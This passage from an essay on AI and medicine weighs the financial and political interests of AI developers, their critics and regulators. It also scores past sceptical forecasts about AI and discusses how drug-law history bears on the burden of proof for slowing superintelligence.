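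This is a good argument for testing AI-designed drugs promptly and for letting hospitals adopt software that works. It is a weaker argument for hurrying to superintelligence, because extinction, unlike the approval of a bad drug, can't be reversed. If eight billion people have 40 years left on average, as Bostrom assumes, an added one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 320,000 years of life, which is more than the highest estimate of what the faster reviews saved. Superintelligence might save far more than a drug law did, but its defenders need evidence other than the history of beta blockers to show that.

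It also isn't clear that people find the victims of delay harder to imagine than the victims of AI. Almost everyone has known somebody with cancer, while extinction is hard to picture. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Harris recalls a Senate forum on AI where the hope of a cure seemed to outweigh any reason to slow down, especially for people with cancer in the family.

### What critics stand to gain

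Critics have careers to protect. If a chatbot cured cancer, Marcus would lose much of the reputation he has built on doubting such systems. If superintelligence turned out to be safe by default, Yudkowsky's institute would have little left to do. Several critics also sell books about the dangers or the hype.

The Future of Life Institute, where Javorsky works, is funded by donations, including a gift of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. To spread her argument about cancer, its *New AI vs. Cancer essay + meme contest* offered a $100 gift card for any meme about the essay that got 1,000 likes, $500 for the most-liked meme and $250 for the staff's favourite. The sums are small, but a prize for likes gives entrants no reason to be accurate, and a meme has even less room than a headline to express uncertainty.

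| Who | What they stand to gain | Rough size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An Anthropic founder | Shares, at the price of the first public sale | $20 billion |
| The Future of Life Institute | Donations, judging by its largest gift | $665 million |
| Author of a book that sells 200,000 copies at $4.50 each in royalties | Income | $900,000 |
| Winner of the meme contest | A gift card | $500 |

The founder's stake is about 22,000 times the author's, but that doesn't show that the founder's judgment is more distorted. Babcock's students misjudged a lawsuit with only a few dollars at stake, and $900,000 may matter more to a writer than another billion does to a founder. The size of the stakes matters more for what people can do with their biased beliefs, since the founder can build the machine and the author has to persuade somebody to stop him.

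Political aims can distort judgment even when no money is involved. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, call it an "untenable middle ground" to recognize AI's harms while leaving room for responsible use. They accept that people have real unmet needs, such as affordable medical advice, and fairly say that a need doesn't prove that a product meets it. But if no use of a chatbot can count as responsible, evidence that a chatbot helps patients can't change their conclusion.

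Drug-company executives might also want to defend their industry's slow timelines, since long and costly trials keep out new competitors. But a drug's patent usually runs for 20 years, starting long before the drug goes on sale, so each year a company cuts from testing can add a year of protected sales. Executives also have reasons to praise AI. Ricks, of Eli Lilly, told an interviewer that predicting a protein's structure is "one maybe 1,000th" of the kind of problems in drug discovery, but he is betting on more narrow models like AlphaFold, as Angelo reported. According to Semafor's *Bayer CEO says AI is powerful tool in drug development*, Bill Anderson says that his industry now designs every new medicine on computers.

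Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Pharma AI Governance* (2026). He therefore has interests in both the drug and AI industries. Yet Chicago Booth's *The Tolan Center for Healthcare Speaker Series* reports that he expects AI to change the drug industry's main benchmarks only modestly in the near term, with larger gains later. His caution is more credible than a rival's because an Anthropic board member gains little by predicting modest near-term results.

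### The accusation of regulatory capture

The best-known attack on the motives behind AI warnings came from David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging start-ups by encouraging state laws (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). On this theory, a large company frightens the public so that governments pass rules only large companies can afford to follow. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

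A week later, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) pointed to SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. This is a good answer as far as small start-ups are concerned.

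It is less good for companies just above the line. If following the law cost every covered company $10 million a year, that would have been 0.14 percent of Anthropic's revenue, then running at $7 billion a year, but 2 percent for a company with $500 million in revenue. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, and the same cost would have been 0.015 percent. The real cost of publishing safety procedures may be much lower than $10 million, but any fixed cost is a smaller share of revenue for a larger company.

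Sacks repeated the charge that month, warning that "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that license drivers) would hold models up in long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answered that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He granted that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

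Other critics complain that Amodei asks for too little regulation. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that he wants to start with transparency laws even though he estimates that powerful AI is only a year or two away. A company that wanted to crush its rivals with heavy rules would be unlikely to ask for light ones. But a company might also ask for light rules to head off stricter ones, so his modest proposals don't rule out every selfish motive.

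Sacks had interests too. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI while he helped shape an executive order against state AI laws. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, called the waivers that allowed this a "sham". Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings, that the job had cost him a lot of money, and that the government's ethics office had approved the waivers.

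### How sceptical forecasts turned out

Optimists have often been wrong about when AI would transform medicine, and sceptics about what it would be able to do.

| Forecast | Who and when | What had happened by late 2026 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model trained only on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Chatbots had answered such questions correctly for years | Wrong |
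| In 2029 AI will still be unable to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that software can check | Gary Marcus, mid-2022 | AI had written several major proofs in Lean, one of them 17 million lines long | Almost certainly wrong |
| No AI will get an A on five of six economics exams before 2029 | Bryan Caplan, January 2023 | GPT-4 got an A on one of his exams within two months | Almost certainly wrong |
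| A new set of very hard mathematics problems will resist AI for "several years at least" | Terence Tao, November 2024 | OpenAI's best model solved about 40 percent of the main set by December 2025 | Mostly wrong |
| AlphaFold won't revolutionize drug discovery | Derek Lowe, 2022 | Hill and Stein had found no shift in early drug research | Right so far |
| AI will keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029 | Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, November 2025 | The date has not arrived | Open |

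These are well-known forecasts, not a random sample, but the mathematical ones failed badly. Marcus had offered to bet $100,000 on a list of five tasks that included the one about proofs, and the Riemann proof came three years before his deadline. He has a partial defence, since he has long argued that neural networks need help from tools that follow exact logical rules, and Lean is such a tool. But his forecast was about what AI would be able to do, and AI produced the proof.

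Hostility to the industry can't explain all of these errors. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, and Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, uses AI in his own work. Some sceptics may have found the alternative too uncomfortable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that people like a well-known sceptical essay mainly because they want it to be true, and its author admits to the same wish.

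The Knight First Amendment Institute published that essay, *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in April 2025. They argued that AI would spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. Their example was a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. In the November forecast in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) expected AI to have an economic impact comparable to the internet's even while such failures continued.

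Sceptics have done better on medicine. Lowe, a medicinal chemist, argued that an unknown protein shape is seldom the reason a drug project fails, and the evidence since then supports him. It is too early to judge Topol and Ricks, because the decade in Amodei's forecast runs until 2036.

### Accepting the power of AI and the slowness of institutions

One group of sceptics bases its position on this mixed record. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think people and organizations, more than the technology, will determine how fast it changes society.

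Kapoor and his two co-authors sort opinions by whether someone takes AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously and assume that superintelligence will remove the obstacles. The authors say that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. People at the opposite extreme treat existing institutions as fixed and try to limit AI to fit them. The authors cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, as an example.

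Kapoor and colleagues apply this to medicine. An executive says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. They think the sceptic is right but stops too early, and should go on to ask how drug testing could become faster without becoming less safe. They suggest looking at what prevents researchers from testing more drugs in computer simulations, and at how regulators could change their procedures. This is a fair criticism of people who cite slow trials only to win an argument, but it doesn't apply to Javorsky, whose plan includes repairing the institutions that delay treatments.

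Their position weakens the benefit argument, though neither side usually mentions this. If institutions limit the pace of medical progress, reforming trials could save many patients with existing AI, while building superintelligence a few years sooner would save few. This reasoning holds only as long as institutions remain the limit. The three authors report a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and say that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. The Riemann proof, which came ten days after their essay, fits that pattern because software could check it. An AI that could do open-ended research would be a more serious problem for their view than the proof is.

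They want many kinds of defence against AI's dangers, and above all a society that can recover from harm. That makes sense for hacking, fraud and even a bad epidemic. But nobody can recover from extinction, so people who think it is likely will still want to slow the technology itself. The three authors also have a stake in this debate, because their essay announces a new nonprofit to study the questions they say others have neglected.

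### Critics who want the same cures

Many critics would be delighted if the promises came true. Javorsky lost her father to cancer, and Harris lost his mother in 2018. Marcus says cancer has killed his mother, an aunt, two close friends and several colleagues. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence. It is hard to accuse these people of not caring about patients, and wanting a cure should, if anything, make them too ready to believe in one.

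Caring about patients doesn't protect anyone from other biases, though. Javorsky's figures on medical knowledge, drug approvals and cancer deaths were wrong or badly supported, and all three made her case look stronger than it was. Three errors in one direction could be chance, but she works for an organization that campaigns for a pause, and a critic would hold the same pattern against an AI company. Her argument that slow trials and poor data limit progress doesn't depend on those figures, just as Amodei's forecast could still be right even though he had shares to sell.

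Each side also tries to put the burden of proof on the other. Under Bostrom and Ord's test, it falls on whoever defends the present state of things. Critics put it on the builders, because extinction is irreversible. That justifies asking the builders for evidence first, but it doesn't justify waiting forever, since deaths during a delay are just as final.

The same conflict has come up in drug law, which the defenders themselves cite as a precedent. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, Congress required companies in 1962 to prove that a drug works before selling it. In the late 1980s AIDS patients protested that they were dying while the FDA waited for proof, and they won earlier access to experimental drugs. The FDA lowered the standard of evidence for people who had little to lose and chose to take the risk, but companies still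 had to test their drugs, and nobody else had to take them.
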